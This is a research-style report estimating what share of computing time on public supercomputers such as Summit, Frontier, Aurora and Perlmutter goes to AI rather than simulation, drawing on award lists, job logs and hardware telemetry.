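Low-precision units can also do 64-bit work, so data sheets are weaker evidence of what a machine suits. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme of 2012, which splits each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces exactly and adds the results at the right scale. A person can work out 1,234 × 5,678 in a similar way, by multiplying 12 and 34 each by 56 and 78. Two pieces per number need four multiplications and eight pieces need up to 64, but on a chip whose low-precision units are hundreds or thousands of times faster than its 64-bit units, the method can still save time.

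*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) shows how to multiply matrices of 64-bit numbers on 8-bit floating-point units, without any 64-bit instructions. Earlier versions of this scheme used 8-bit integers, but Nvidia has cut the B300's integer rate to about 1/24 of the B200's. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) therefore adapts a newer version of the scheme to floating-point units, where it needs much less computation than the original.

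Argonne National Laboratory's project description *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* cites speed-ups of up to 13.2 times for matrix multiplication on chips such as Blackwell. The speed and accuracy of emulation depend on the range of values in the matrices, so the project is investigating when the method is safe.

Whole programs speed up less than multiplication alone. Nvidia reports a 1.5-fold speed-up for Quantum Espresso, a program that simulates materials. A 13.2-fold speed-up in multiplication would produce that result if multiplication took 36% of the original running time. By default, Nvidia's software checks the input, sets how many bits to emulate, and uses the native units if emulation wouldn't help. With these settings, BerkeleyGW, another materials program, was as accurate as with native arithmetic.

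AMD, which sells chips with fast 64-bit units, is the most prominent critic of emulation. According to Dataconomy, AMD researcher Nicholas Malaya argues that emulation works well on Linpack but can fail on equations with high condition numbers, such as those in combustion and materials programs. He also objects that Nvidia's method needs about twice the memory for the matrices and doesn't fully follow the standard for 64-bit arithmetic, for instance in how it treats invalid results. Dan Ernst of Nvidia concedes some gaps but says details such as the difference between positive and negative zero don't matter to most users, according to TechBriefly (2026).

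Both companies have products to sell, but the memory objection doesn't depend on AMD's claims. Lockwood points out in *Ozaki scheme* that many simulations already run short of memory. More fundamentally, the scheme speeds up only matrix multiplication. Four of the eight simulations that Kwack and colleagues tested would probably gain little, because they rely on particle methods or on sparse equations, whose tables of numbers are mostly zeros.

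Other simulations don't need 64 bits. A weather forecast, for example, starts from measurements whose errors are far larger than those from 32-bit rounding. Nvidia made the matrix products in ecTrans, a weather forecasting library, 2.4 times as fast by emulating 32-bit arithmetic on 16-bit units. The results were at least as accurate as with native 32-bit arithmetic. Malaya acknowledges in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of FP64 Precision Arithmetic* that many simulation teams are now trying lower precisions, though he expects significant difficulties.

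Nvidia and AMD have responded in opposite ways. Nvidia's Rubin specifications list 200 trillion operations per second for emulated 64-bit matrix multiplication, six times the native rate, so a careless reader could mistake Rubin for a much better simulation chip than the H100. AMD (2026) instead plans to combine fast native 64-bit units and low-precision units in one chip, the MI430X. The precision ratio would be of little help in telling what a machine built with MI430X chips is used for.

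### What the chips can rule out

Chips at the extremes do rule out some uses. A machine with 100,000 B300s would have a native 64-bit peak of 0.125 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Frontier's Linpack score. Nobody would build it for conventional 64-bit simulation, though it could still run programs that consist mostly of matrix multiplication. At the other extreme, LineShine, even at its full mixed-precision speed, would need about two years for a training run as large as Grok 4's. It could train smaller models, but it is too slow to be competitive in frontier AI.

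Most machines from before Blackwell are harder to classify. xAI built Colossus to train Grok, but judged by its chips alone, it could be the world's best simulation machine. In March 2025, its H100-class chips had a combined 64-bit peak of about 13 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, nearly five times LineShine's.

Whether a chip counts as an AI chip can depend partly on how it has been used. For chips missing from their reference dataset, Pilz and colleagues looked for low-precision formats, matrix units and fast memory. They also looked for evidence that someone had trained a notable model on the chip.

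Summit's V100s, with a ratio of 16, suited both simulation and the AI training of their time. Finding out how much of each Summit did requires records of which projects received its node-hours and which programs they ran.

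## Measuring the AI share of a public supercomputer, with Summit as the example

*Learning to Scale the Summit*, by Joubert, Messer and colleagues, used records from Summit's first few years to show that about a third of its projects actively used AI. The share of the machine's time that went to AI was probably much lower. The gap between the two figures depends on how Oak Ridge allocates time and on what its records contain.

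### How projects get time

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) ran Summit from 2018 to November 2024 and now runs Frontier. It has distributed most of the computing time on both machines through three programmes. The largest is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), whose reviewers judge a proposal's scientific merit and, separately, whether the team's software can make use of such a large machine. The second, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), serves specific aims of the US Department of Energy, and its projects tend to use long-established software. Under the third, the facility's director allocates time, partly to teams preparing to apply to the other two. Applicants to INCITE and ALCC typically request three to five times the available time, according to Tourassi, Shankar and Wang of Oak Ridge.

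In 2021, during the period of the Summit study, OLCF aimed to give roughly 60% of computing time to INCITE, 20% to ALCC and 20% to the director's projects. The target was 60%, 30% and 10% in 2019, according to OLCF, and has since returned to that split. The time that projects actually receive can differ a lot from the target. The 2023 figures below come from *High-Performance Computing Facility 2023 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2024), and the 2024 figures come from OLCF.

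| | INCITE | ALCC | Director's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2023 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Summit, 2023 | 72.0% | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Frontier, 2023 | 46.4% | 37.6% | 16.0% |
| Target, 2024 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Frontier, 2024 | 61.8% | 28.1% | 10.1% |

The director's share for 2023 includes the Exascale Computing Project, a national effort to prepare software for machines like Frontier. ALCC's share of Summit was low in 2023 partly because the programme stopped offering the machine halfway through the year.

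### What records an award leaves

The award lists are public. For each project, INCITE (2026) gives the lead researcher, the field, a summary of the research and the node-hours on each machine. Gaute Hagen, a physicist at Oak Ridge, received 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier for work on the structure of atomic nuclei, plus 1,200,000 on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris, two machines at Argonne. These node-hours should not be added together because the three machines have different servers.

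A project's summary often makes the type of work fairly clear. OLCF (2026) lists 470,000 node-hours on Frontier for a study of the gas between galaxies, and 550,000 on Aurora for a project on design guided by natural-language prompts. The second project involves AI. The first may too, since a summary that doesn't mention AI is only weak evidence that the team isn't using it.

The computing time awarded to projects also differs from the time they use. INCITE projects were awarded 38.8 million node-hours on Frontier in 2024 and used 43.4 million, 12% more. On Summit in 2023, INCITE projects used 119.5% of their award according to the text of Abraham and colleagues' report, but about 115% according to its table. OLCF tracks the node-hours of every job by project and user, but its annual reports break down use mainly by programme and job size, not by type of computing.

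### Four measures of the AI share

There are four ways to measure how much of a public machine's work is AI. Each needs more detailed records than the one before.

| Measure | Records needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that mention AI | Proposals or summaries | Counts light and heavy use equally |
| Node-hours awarded to those projects | Award lists | Counts all of a project's time as AI |
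| Node-hours used by AI jobs | Logs of individual jobs | Depends on classifying jobs correctly |
| Operations spent on AI | Hardware counters | Adds up operations of different precision |

The third measure is the share of the machine's time that goes to AI:

AI share of time = sum over all projects of (node-hours used × fraction spent on AI) ÷ total node-hours used

The measures can differ widely. Suppose ten projects use equal numbers of node-hours. One spends 90% of them on AI, three spend 5% each, and the other six don't use AI. Four of the ten projects use AI, so the share by projects is 40%. The share by node-hours awarded is also 40%, because the projects are the same size. But the share by node-hours used is only (90% + 3 × 5%) ÷ 10 = 10.5%.

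If the AI-heavy project were three times as large as each of the others, the first measure would still be 40%, but the second would rise to 50% and the third to about 24%.

Counting operations can raise the share again. If the AI jobs in the original case performed ten times as many operations per node-hour as the simulations, AI would account for 54% of all operations but only 10.5% of node-hours. A tenfold difference is plausible for Summit, whose chips were 16 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 64-bit. Operations are the right measure for comparing a machine's AI work with the size of a known training run, while node-hours used are better for finding out how the machine's time is used.

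### What the Summit study counted

Joubert and colleagues, all staff at Oak Ridge, examined projects on Summit from its start in 2018 to awards for 2022. They counted in project-years, so a project that ran for three years counts three times. Of the 662 project-years, 352 came from the director's programme, 147 from INCITE, 72 from ALCC, 62 from the Exascale Computing Project, 12 from research on COVID-19 and 17 from finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for outstanding supercomputing work. The researchers analysed the finalists separately, so the main results cover 645 project-years.

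The researchers relied mainly on the proposals, which usually have about ten pages of narrative for INCITE and ALCC but only about one page for the director's programme. A team could easily leave a minor use of AI out of a one-page narrative. The researchers sometimes also checked publications or asked the staff who worked with a project.

A project counted as using AI if its members had deliberately chosen to use it and had said so. Without this rule, a team could count as an AI user because the supplier of its mathematical software had tuned the code with machine learning, even if nobody on the team knew. The rule also excludes teams that use a standard library containing a trained model as a matter of routine. A count based on this rule will therefore miss a growing share of AI use as AI methods become routine.

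The definition is broad in other ways. Most of the AI projects used neural networks, but the study also counted older statistical methods, including some forms of linear regression. It also counted AI work on two smaller clusters that shared Summit's file system, because proposals didn't always make clear which machine would do the work. Some of the "AI projects on Summit" may therefore have run their AI elsewhere.

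By this definition, a third of the projects actively used AI and another 8% used it indirectly. In INCITE, active use rose from 20% of projects in 2019 to about 31% by the end of the study. A further 28% were planning or exploring the use of AI, had used it before, or used it indirectly. Joubert and colleagues say the remaining projects made up a third of INCITE, but their figures leave 41%. They couldn't tell whether these teams had no need for AI or lacked the expertise or resources to use it.

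ALCC had a high AI share in 2019–20, but from a small number of projects. Teams in the Exascale Computing Project used AI less because they had committed to their goals early. The COVID-19 projects used AI heavily, for instance to search for drugs.

Biology, computer science and materials science had the most AI projects. Computer science includes research on machine learning, and materials scientists often used trained models of the forces between atoms. Engineering, earth science and fusion research also had many active users, and many projects that were still testing whether the models were reliable enough.

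Summit's most prominent projects used AI more often than the rest. Ten of the 17 Gordon Bell finalists (59%) used it. Anyone who judged Summit by its famous results would therefore overestimate how common AI was among its projects.

### The ways AI entered simulations

Joubert and colleagues sorted the projects by what AI did in them. The table leaves out two categories for mixed and unclear cases.

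| Use | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Submodel | Replaces part of a simulation | Radiation in a climate simulation |
| Surrogate model | Replaces a whole simulation with a faster approximation | A model trained on simulations of a fusion device |
| Analysis | Helps researchers interpret a simulation's results | Studying simulated molecules with a neural network |
| Classification | Sorts data, with little or no simulation | Finding rare events in space |
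| Steering | Guides a computation as it runs | Sampling cases that the simulation has neglected |
| Loop | Exchanges results with a simulation repeatedly | Simulating molecules to improve a model |
| Mathematical algorithm | Speeds up a general calculation | Shrinking a system of equations |
| Fault detection | Finds errors in a run | Spotting a defect in a simulation |

Submodels were the most common use. Together with classification, analysis, surrogate models and trained models of atomic forces, they made up more than three-quarters of the total. This part of the study leaves out the director's programme and includes projects that were only planning to use AI. Each project is counted in only one category, even if it used AI in several ways.

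*AI-coupled HPC Workflow Applications, Middleware and Performance* (Brewer, Gainaru and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler scheme, based on where the AI runs relative to the simulation. The AI can run inside the simulation as a submodel or surrogate, outside it to control which simulations run, or alongside it to analyse the output. Brewer and colleagues expect more and more programs to combine all three.

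For many of these uses, it is hard to decide how many node-hours to count as AI. Three of the Gordon Bell finalists each ran on at least 4,096 of Summit's roughly 4,600 servers. One trained neural networks to detect extreme weather in images, which is clearly AI. Another simulated an earthquake and used a neural network only to help solve the equations faster, so most people would call it a simulation. The third simulated the motion of water and copper atoms, but used a trained neural network to calculate the forces between them at each step. An analyst could reasonably count it as either AI or simulation.

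The same problem arises when a team runs simulations only to produce training data. Brewer and colleagues treat this as a separate pattern, in which simulation improves an AI model. Those node-hours count as AI if the analyst classifies jobs by their purpose, but as simulation if the analyst classifies them by the calculations they perform.

### Why the study didn't count hours used

Joubert and colleagues measured each project's size by the node-hours it was initially awarded, and reported their main results as numbers or percentages of projects. They considered counting the hours actually used, or the computing devoted to AI, but decided this was beyond the scope of their work. They also thought it could be misleading, because an AI method can save a lot of computing while needing very little itself.

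Suppose a climate simulation takes 1,000 node-hours, 800 of which go to calculating radiation. If a trained submodel does that part in 8 node-hours, the whole simulation takes 208. AI has then cut the computing by 79%, but it accounts for less than 4% of the hours used.

This is a good reason not to judge the importance of AI by the hours it uses. But the hours are still needed to work out how much of a machine's capacity or electricity goes to AI. The study left that figure out, and for this simulation it would be 4%.

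### Classifying jobs from their logs

Measuring the hours used by AI requires deciding which of thousands of jobs are AI jobs. *Characterizing Machine Learning I/O Workloads on Leadership Scale HPC Systems*, by Paul, Karimi and Wang, shows how to do this on Summit with logs from Darshan, a tool that records which files a program reads and writes. They chose 42 keywords linked to machine learning and searched for them in the names of programs and files.

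Summit ran 845,036 jobs in 2020, and 23,389 of them, or 2.8%, matched a keyword. Only 279,642 jobs had a Darshan log, and the matches make up 8.4% of those. The AI share is 2.8% if none of the jobs without logs used AI, and 8.4% if they used it as often as the jobs with logs. Darshan writes its log when a program shuts down, so a job that crashes or runs out of time may not leave one. If AI jobs end this way more often than other jobs, the true share is higher than 8.4%.

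Keywords can also match jobs that don't use AI and miss jobs that do. Names such as "tensorflow" are fairly reliable signs of AI, but the list also includes "prediction", "regression" and "epoch". An epoch is one pass through the training data, but EPOCH is also a program that simulates plasmas. A simulation with a trained submodel might not match any keyword. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete. They wanted enough examples to study how AI jobs use storage, and weren't trying to measure AI's share of the machine.

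The percentages also count jobs, which vary widely in size. About 78% of the AI jobs ran on 45 servers or fewer and were limited to two hours, so each could use at most 90 node-hours. Only 77 AI jobs ran on 922 servers or more. A job that used all 4,608 servers for the maximum of 24 hours would take about 110,600 node-hours, as much as roughly 1,200 of those smaller jobs at their limit. A few such runs could change AI's share of the hours while barely changing its share of the jobs.

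Other methods track the software a job loads. NERSC, a public computing centre in Berkeley, California, records which libraries users' Python programs import. This detects AI libraries that users installed themselves, but again misses some jobs that hit their time limit. An import also doesn't show how much of the job was AI. The programming language is even less informative. An earlier analysis by NERSC found Python in about a quarter of jobs but only 4.2% of node-hours, because most users ran it to organise other programs that did the heavy computing.

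Process names, which identify the programs running on a server, have recently become harder to interpret. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) describes a cluster where AI coding agents such as Claude Code submit a substantial share of the jobs. Agents and people use the same accounts, so the researchers traced each process back to the program that started it. This shows whether a person or an agent submitted a job, but not whether the job itself was AI computing. An agent can launch an ordinary fluid simulation, which should not be counted as AI computing.

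Hardware counters record which parts of a chip are active, so they can help classify jobs without relying on names. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a month of counter readings, taken every ten seconds on Perlmutter, NERSC's main machine. Of 75,703 jobs, 44% used only the ordinary 64-bit units, which suggests simulation, and 6% used only the matrix units, which suggests AI. Another 18% used both and are ambiguous, because Perlmutter's matrix units can also do 64-bit arithmetic for simulations.

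The threshold for counting a unit as used was also low, in some cases just over 0.5% of a job's cycles on average. A job that used the matrix units only briefly could fall into the mixed group. A node-hour also counts in full even if most of the server is idle, and 12% of the jobs that ran on a single four-GPU server never used three of the GPUs.

Combining several kinds of records would probably give the most reliable result. A keyword could identify a likely AI job, and the counters could then show whether it used the matrix units. *I/O performance analysis of machine learning workloads on leadership scale supercomputer* does part of this by matching 15,165 of the AI jobs from Summit with records of how much power their processors drew. Power records can show whether a job kept its GPUs busy, but not which calculations they were doing.

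### From a third of projects to a share of time

The Summit study is good evidence that AI was a common research tool on the machine by 2022 and that its use in INCITE was growing. Converting "a third of projects" into a share of computing time takes two more steps, and the study provides data for only the first.

The first step is to weight the programmes by their share of computing time. The director's programme supplied 55% of the project-years behind the main result but was due to receive about 20% of the time, including the Exascale Computing Project's share. INCITE supplied 23% of the project-years and was due to receive about 60% of the time. If an average of 25% of INCITE projects used AI over the period, halfway between the first and last figures, then about 36% of projects outside INCITE must have used it to bring the total to a third. Weighting these two rates by time gives an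 AI share of 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 36%, or about 29%. This assumes that AI projects received as much time as other projects in the same programme.

The second step is to multiply that share by the fraction of their time that these projects spent on AI, which is unknown. If it was 10%, AI took up about 3% of Summit's time, and if it was half, about 15%. We can't work out the fraction from the job logs, because 2.8% or 8.4% of jobs could account for almost any share of the hours. Even if the projects did nothing but AI, the AI share would be about 29%, so counting all of Summit's capacity as AI computing probably overstates the time it spent on AI by a factor of three or more.

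## What today's public supercomputers are used for

Simulation still appears to take most of the computing time on Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter, three of the main US machines for open science, although many projects now include some AI. The operators don't seem to publish the share of time that goes to AI, so this conclusion relies on published lists of projects, hours by programme or field and, for Perlmutter, measurements of which parts of the chips were busy. Much less is public about the machines for nuclear weapons work. Governments have also begun to pay for machines built mainly for AI.

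### Frontier and Aurora

Users ran jobs on Frontier for 72.5 million node-hours in 2024, 87% of the hours available, according to *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025). Jobs that occupied at least a fifth of the machine took 58% of the hours, down from 79% the year before. A job that size could be a simulation or a training run, so these figures don't show how much of the time went to AI.

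The assessment also includes pictures of seven projects run on Frontier that year. One trained an AI model to find artificial versions of an enzyme. Another built an emulator, which imitates a climate simulation with much less computation. The other five simulated molecules, the expanding universe, an atomic nucleus, a material harder than diamond, and supersonic gas flow. The gas-flow simulation used 90% of Frontier's GPUs at once. Some of these five may also have used trained models inside the simulation. The laboratory chose which projects to show, so they are not a random sample of its work.

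The award lists are better evidence. For 2026, INCITE gave 75 projects 60% of the available time on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris. The table gives one of the simpler measures, node-hours awarded to projects that say they use AI, for two samples. The samples are the ten projects OLCF highlighted in its announcement and the first eleven INCITE project sheets in alphabetical order.

| | Ten highlighted projects | First eleven project sheets |
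|---|---|---|
| Projects that use AI | 5 | 2 |
| Node-hours awarded on Frontier | 4.5 million | 5.7 million |
| AI projects' share on Frontier | 0% | 18% |
| Node-hours awarded on Aurora | 4.8 million | 6.4 million |
| AI projects' share on Aurora | 80% | 20% |

The highlighted projects probably overstate AI's role, because a press office has reason to choose appealing projects. The alphabetical sample is less selective, but it favours titles that begin with "AI". The 18% on Frontier comes entirely from one such project, "AI-Controlled Adaptive Modeling of Subsurface Geothermal Systems".

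The two samples share one project, so together they contain 20 different projects. Six of these (30%) use AI, which is close to the one-third found on Summit. The AI projects received 10% of the sample's hours on Frontier and 39% on Aurora. This difference may be real, since Argonne promotes Aurora heavily for AI, but a few large awards could also produce it.

The share of time spent on AI itself is probably lower. The geothermal project will use its million node-hours on Frontier to simulate how water and heat move through hot rock, with AI controlling the model. A drug-discovery project with 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora will first run quantum simulations of RNA and metal ions, then train an AI model on the results. The summaries don't include either project's split between simulation and AI.

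A broader definition of AI work could also raise the share. One chemistry project received 1.2 million node-hours on Aurora to calculate reaction rates. It won't train a model, but according to its summary, useful AI for this field needs far larger databases than exist today, and the project would help to fill them. Counting it as AI would raise AI's share of Aurora's hours in the alphabetical sample from 20% to 39%.

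Aurora opened to researchers in January 2025. *Aurora's First Year*, from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), describes its use by field but doesn't give the computing hours for each. Biologists combined AI with simulation to predict how viruses evolve, engineers simulated the air around aircraft, and fusion researchers used both AI and simulation. One team simulated how light affects a material of more than a trillion atoms (ALCF, 2025).

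OLCF's announcement calls Aurora the world's fastest AI machine, presumably because of its result on the mixed-precision Linpack test. *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) lists Aurora first on that test with 11.6 exaflops, though El Capitan has since overtaken it. Aurora's speed ranking doesn't show what people use it for.

Argonne has also begun to offer a service that lets researchers send requests to language models running on the laboratory's machines, without setting up the models themselves. This will make AI use harder to count from award lists, because a team with a simulation project could use the service every day without mentioning it in a proposal. The service's records of chips and hours used would be a better source.

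### Perlmutter

The best public data on what a supercomputer's chips do comes from Perlmutter. *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, by Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues, analysed more than 135,000 Perlmutter jobs from July 2024. Every second, the monitoring system recorded the fraction of time that each type of arithmetic unit was active. The researchers multiplied these fractions by the units' peak speeds to estimate how many operations the units performed.

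| Type of unit | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 64-bit | 33.4% |
| Matrix units, assumed to run at 64 bits | 30.2% |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 35.9% |
| Ordinary 16-bit | 0.5% |

On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the operations were at 64 bits, the precision that most simulations use. The 0.5% is not the AI share, because some AI programs run at 32 bits and the study covers only the GPUs with 40 GB of memory. Perlmutter also has 256 servers whose GPUs have 80 GB, which may attract users with large AI models.

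The bigger uncertainty is about the matrix units, because the monitoring system doesn't record their precision. Austin and colleagues assume that these units ran almost entirely at 64 bits. They argue that 16-bit AI work would also have kept the ordinary 16-bit units busy, and those were hardly used. But a training program can do its matrix arithmetic at 16 bits and most of the rest at 32, which would barely use the ordinary 16-bit units. The researchers acknowledge that something like this is possible but think it was rare.

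The assumption matters a great deal because the matrix units in Perlmutter's A100 GPUs can do 16 times as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 64. The next table shows how the result changes if the matrix units spent part of their active time on 16-bit work.

| Part of matrix-unit time at 16 bits | 16-bit share of all operations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 34% |

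Data from March 2025 suggest that some of it did. In the month that Cankur and colleagues examined, 4,463 jobs used only the matrix units and 2,694 used them with the ordinary 32-bit units. Only 178 jobs used the ordinary 16-bit units. Simulations that use the matrix units at 64 bits would normally keep the ordinary 64-bit units busy as well, so many of the 7,157 jobs in the first two groups were probably AI jobs. Some may have been simulations whose 64-bit activity was too low to count.

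Those jobs make up 9% of the total. Including jobs that used only 32-bit units, some of which may also be AI, raises this to 15%. AI therefore plausibly accounts for about 9 to 15% of Perlmutter's jobs, although AI jobs that also used the 64-bit units would raise that share. Its share of hours could be quite different, because about 85% of the jobs ran on one server each, while the few large ones used a disproportionate part of the machine.

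AI was a much smaller part of NERSC's work before Perlmutter. NERSC's *N10 Workload Analysis* puts four common machine-learning packages at less than 0.3% of the centre's workload in 2017. Yet 120 of the 168 people who answered a NERSC survey on machine learning used it or wanted to. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, but the gap shows that counting interested users can be a misleading way to estimate computing time.

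NERSC also reports its computing time by the Energy Department office that sponsors the work. In 2024, 40% went to basic energy sciences, which include chemistry and materials, and 20% to high-energy physics. Nuclear physics, fusion, and biological and environmental research received 12% each. The office for advanced computing research received 2%, but this is not the AI share, because a chemist who trains a model is counted under chemistry.

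### Machines in Europe and Japan

Published figures for AI's share of use are just as hard to find for the large public machines outside the United States. AIwire reports that researchers in a project called ELLIOT are using LUMI, in Finland, to train foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks, but one project isn't enough to work out how much of LUMI's time goes to AI. There also seem to be no published shares for Leonardo in Italy, JUPITER in Germany, Alps in Switzerland or Fugaku in Japan. Anyone who needs a figure for one of these machines would have to ask its operator for job records or classify its award list by hand.

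### El Capitan and nuclear weapons simulation

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so its weapons laboratories use simulations, along with smaller experiments and data from old tests, to judge whether ageing warheads are safe and would still work. Livermore shares the machine with the other two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia.

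Most of the work on El Capitan is secret. INCITE doesn't award time on it, so there is no public list of projects like the one for Frontier. Livermore promotes the machine for both AI and simulation, but doesn't seem to have published how it divides the time between them. The chips don't indicate the split either, because they are fast at both.

Even a small share of El Capitan's time would be a lot of AI computing. The machine has the capacity of about 44,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, so a tenth of its time would equal about 4,400 H100s running constantly, or 60% of Frontier's entire capacity.

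The weapons laboratories use AI on classified machines. Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025 and then installed OpenAI's reasoning models on it for national security research, according to AIwire's *Happening Now*. Running the models is inference, which can take far less computing than training. *Happening Now* doesn't give the share of Venado that the models use.

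### Public machines built for AI

Some newer public supercomputers were built for AI. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is one of a set of computers that the British government funds for AI research. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100 in 8-bit calculations, so its AI capacity is about three-quarters of Frontier's. AI should account for a high share of its use, but scientists can also run simulations on the same chips, so confirming that would require usage records.

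The United States is planning much larger AI machines. AIwire reported in 2025 that the Energy Department's laboratories would get seven new supercomputers. In *Director's Letter*, Papka, who directs Argonne's computing facility, names five at Argonne. Tara, Minerva and Janus are for the facility's broader user community. The laboratory is developing Equinox and Solstice with private companies for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI.

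Nvidia has announced that Equinox will have 10,000 of its Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000. At the B200's 8-bit speed, Solstice would have the capacity of about 227,000 H100s, or 31 times Frontier's. If the companies pay part of the cost, they may get part of the computing time. The amount left for public research would then matter as much as the split between AI and simulation.

Solstice's usefulness for simulation would depend heavily on which Blackwell chip it uses, so it can't be judged from a description that says only "Blackwell". With B200s, its 64-bit peak would be 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about twice El Capitan's Linpack score. With B300s, the peak would be only about a thirtieth as high.

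Oak Ridge is taking AI into account for Discovery, a new general-purpose machine that Shankar (2025), in *Welcome*, lists for 2028. When the laboratory asked companies for offers, it included a test called FORGE, which measures how fast and efficiently a machine trains a language model on scientific text. Another test uses a neural network to analyse data from neutron experiments as the data arrive. Abraham and colleagues attribute the choice of FORGE to the growing importance of AI on such machines.

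The EU's AI Factories programme adds AI machines and support staff to public supercomputing centres. A centre can therefore run an AI machine alongside an older one for simulation. Anyone reporting AI's share of use should specify whether the figure covers one machine or the whole centre.

### What it takes to train a language model on a public machine

Public machines can train useful language models, but not the largest ones. The amount of computing depends mainly on the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and on the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text:

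FLOP for training ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a Frontier server performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Dividing the training FLOP by this number gives node-hours, and multiplying node-hours by four, the number of chips in each server, gives chip-hours.

| Training run | Node-hours | Chip-hours | Share of Frontier's use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
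| 10 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | 680 | 2,700 | 0.001% |
| 20 billion parameters, 257 billion tokens | 14,000 | 56,000 | 0.02% |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2.9 million | 11.4 million | 4% |
| xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | 227 million | 907 million | 313% |

The first row is based on an Oak Ridge project whose text collection had 20 to 30 billion tokens. John Gounley, who worked on it, told FedScoop that this was enough text to start training a large language model in earnest. The second row uses the amount of text in the FORGE test. The model sizes in both rows are assumptions, and the hours would change in proportion to them.

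A team could do either of the first two runs with a modest award. Projects that received time from Oak Ridge's director in 2024 got 28,800 node-hours on average, enough to train the 20-billion-parameter model twice. The third run would need more than twice the largest Frontier award in the two INCITE samples, which was 1.2 million node-hours for a study of HIV.

These figures include only the final run. At the AI companies with published data, developing a model took about four to ten times as much computing as the final run. At those ratios, developing the 70-billion-parameter model would use 16 to 39% of the node-hours that Frontier's users had in 2024. The estimates also assume 40% utilisation. At 20%, every run would take twice as long.

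In an award of this kind for 2026, Argonne gave a University of Michigan team a million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models for materials, which will learn from several types of data. Each node is a server with six GPUs, so the award equals 6 million chip-hours, or about 1.1% of what Aurora could supply in a year if it ran nonstop. The team may need some of that time to prepare data and run tests, so the final training run could use much less.

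Argonne also has a project called AuroraGPT that builds foundation models for science, according to ALCF's *Director's Letter*. The number of chip-hours it uses doesn't seem to be public.

### Should public machines move towards AI?

Papka argues for more AI. Experiments and simulations are producing more data, and he considers the traditional system, in which researchers submit a job and wait their turn, too slow for much of this work. At Argonne's X-ray source, scientists can now analyse data almost immediately and adjust an experiment while it is running. He also thinks researchers need a stable and transparent place to use AI at scale, which a public laboratory can provide.

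This is a good argument for adding AI services, but they may need only a small part of a machine. An Aurora server has 768 GB of GPU memory, so two servers could hold a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits. A hundred copies would occupy 200 of Aurora's 10,624 servers, or about 2%. Training new models can take far more servers, leaving less machine time for simulation.

The case against a large shift towards AI is based on what researchers currently run. Austin and colleagues note that Perlmutter runs many 64-bit operations, while AI is pushing chip manufacturers to favour lower precision. They also warn that memory speed isn't keeping up with arithmetic speed. They don't ask for a limit on AI, but if they are right, a centre that buys the best chips for AI could end up with a worse machine for most of its users.

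How much worse depends on what slows the simulations down. Cankur and colleagues found that memory speed was the main limit for 81% of jobs on Perlmutter. Many of these jobs could run faster on an AI chip with slower 64-bit units if its memory was faster. Austin and colleagues put the memory-limited share at only 46%, but they counted one-second samples instead of jobs and combined all types of arithmetic. Cankur and colleagues also suggest that some 64-bit programs could do part of their work at lower precision, though this won't be safe for every simulation.

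The claim that AI is already leaving simulation short of computing time is weaker. Researchers asked INCITE for 141 million node-hours in 2026. If Frontier's INCITE awards were as large as in 2024 and the programme could use 60% of Aurora's and Polaris's maximum hours, the supply was at most about 97 million. On those assumptions, demand was about 1.5 times supply, well below the typical three to five times. The true ratio is somewhat higher, because no machine runs all the time.

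Frontier also had about 11 million unused node-hours in 2024, although some idle time is unavoidable because servers have to wait while the system gathers enough of them for a large job. INCITE projects were slightly behind in using their hours for much of the year. In October, Oak Ridge stopped penalising projects that had gone over their award, as long as they had used less than 125% of it. This measure would have been unnecessary if time on Frontier had been severely short.

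Another objection to converting existing machines is that science would lose more than AI would gain. Frontier has about 0.5% of the AI capacity of Colossus 2, so it could not compete with the leading companies even if it ran only AI work. It could still train models for fields that companies neglect. But some of those models are trained on data from simulations, as in the drug-discovery project on Aurora, so cutting simulation time would hold them back too.

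The case is stronger for separate AI machines paid for with new money, since these take no hours away from simulation. Simulation is at greater risk when a centre replaces an old machine. If Discovery has fast memory and good 64-bit performance, Oak Ridge could give more time to AI and still offer its other users a better machine than Frontier. If it doesn't, simulation users could be worse off even if their share of the hours stays the same.

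### AI shares by machine

The figures for Frontier and Aurora are calculated from the alphabetical sample of eleven projects, and the job figure for Perlmutter is calculated from the types of unit that jobs used. A dash means there seems to be no published figure.

| Machine | Measure | AI share | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Node-hours awarded to projects that use AI | about 18% | 2026 |
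| Frontier | Node-hours used for AI | – | 2024 |
| Aurora | Node-hours awarded to projects that use AI | about 20% | 2026 |
| Aurora | Node-hours used for AI | – | 2025 |
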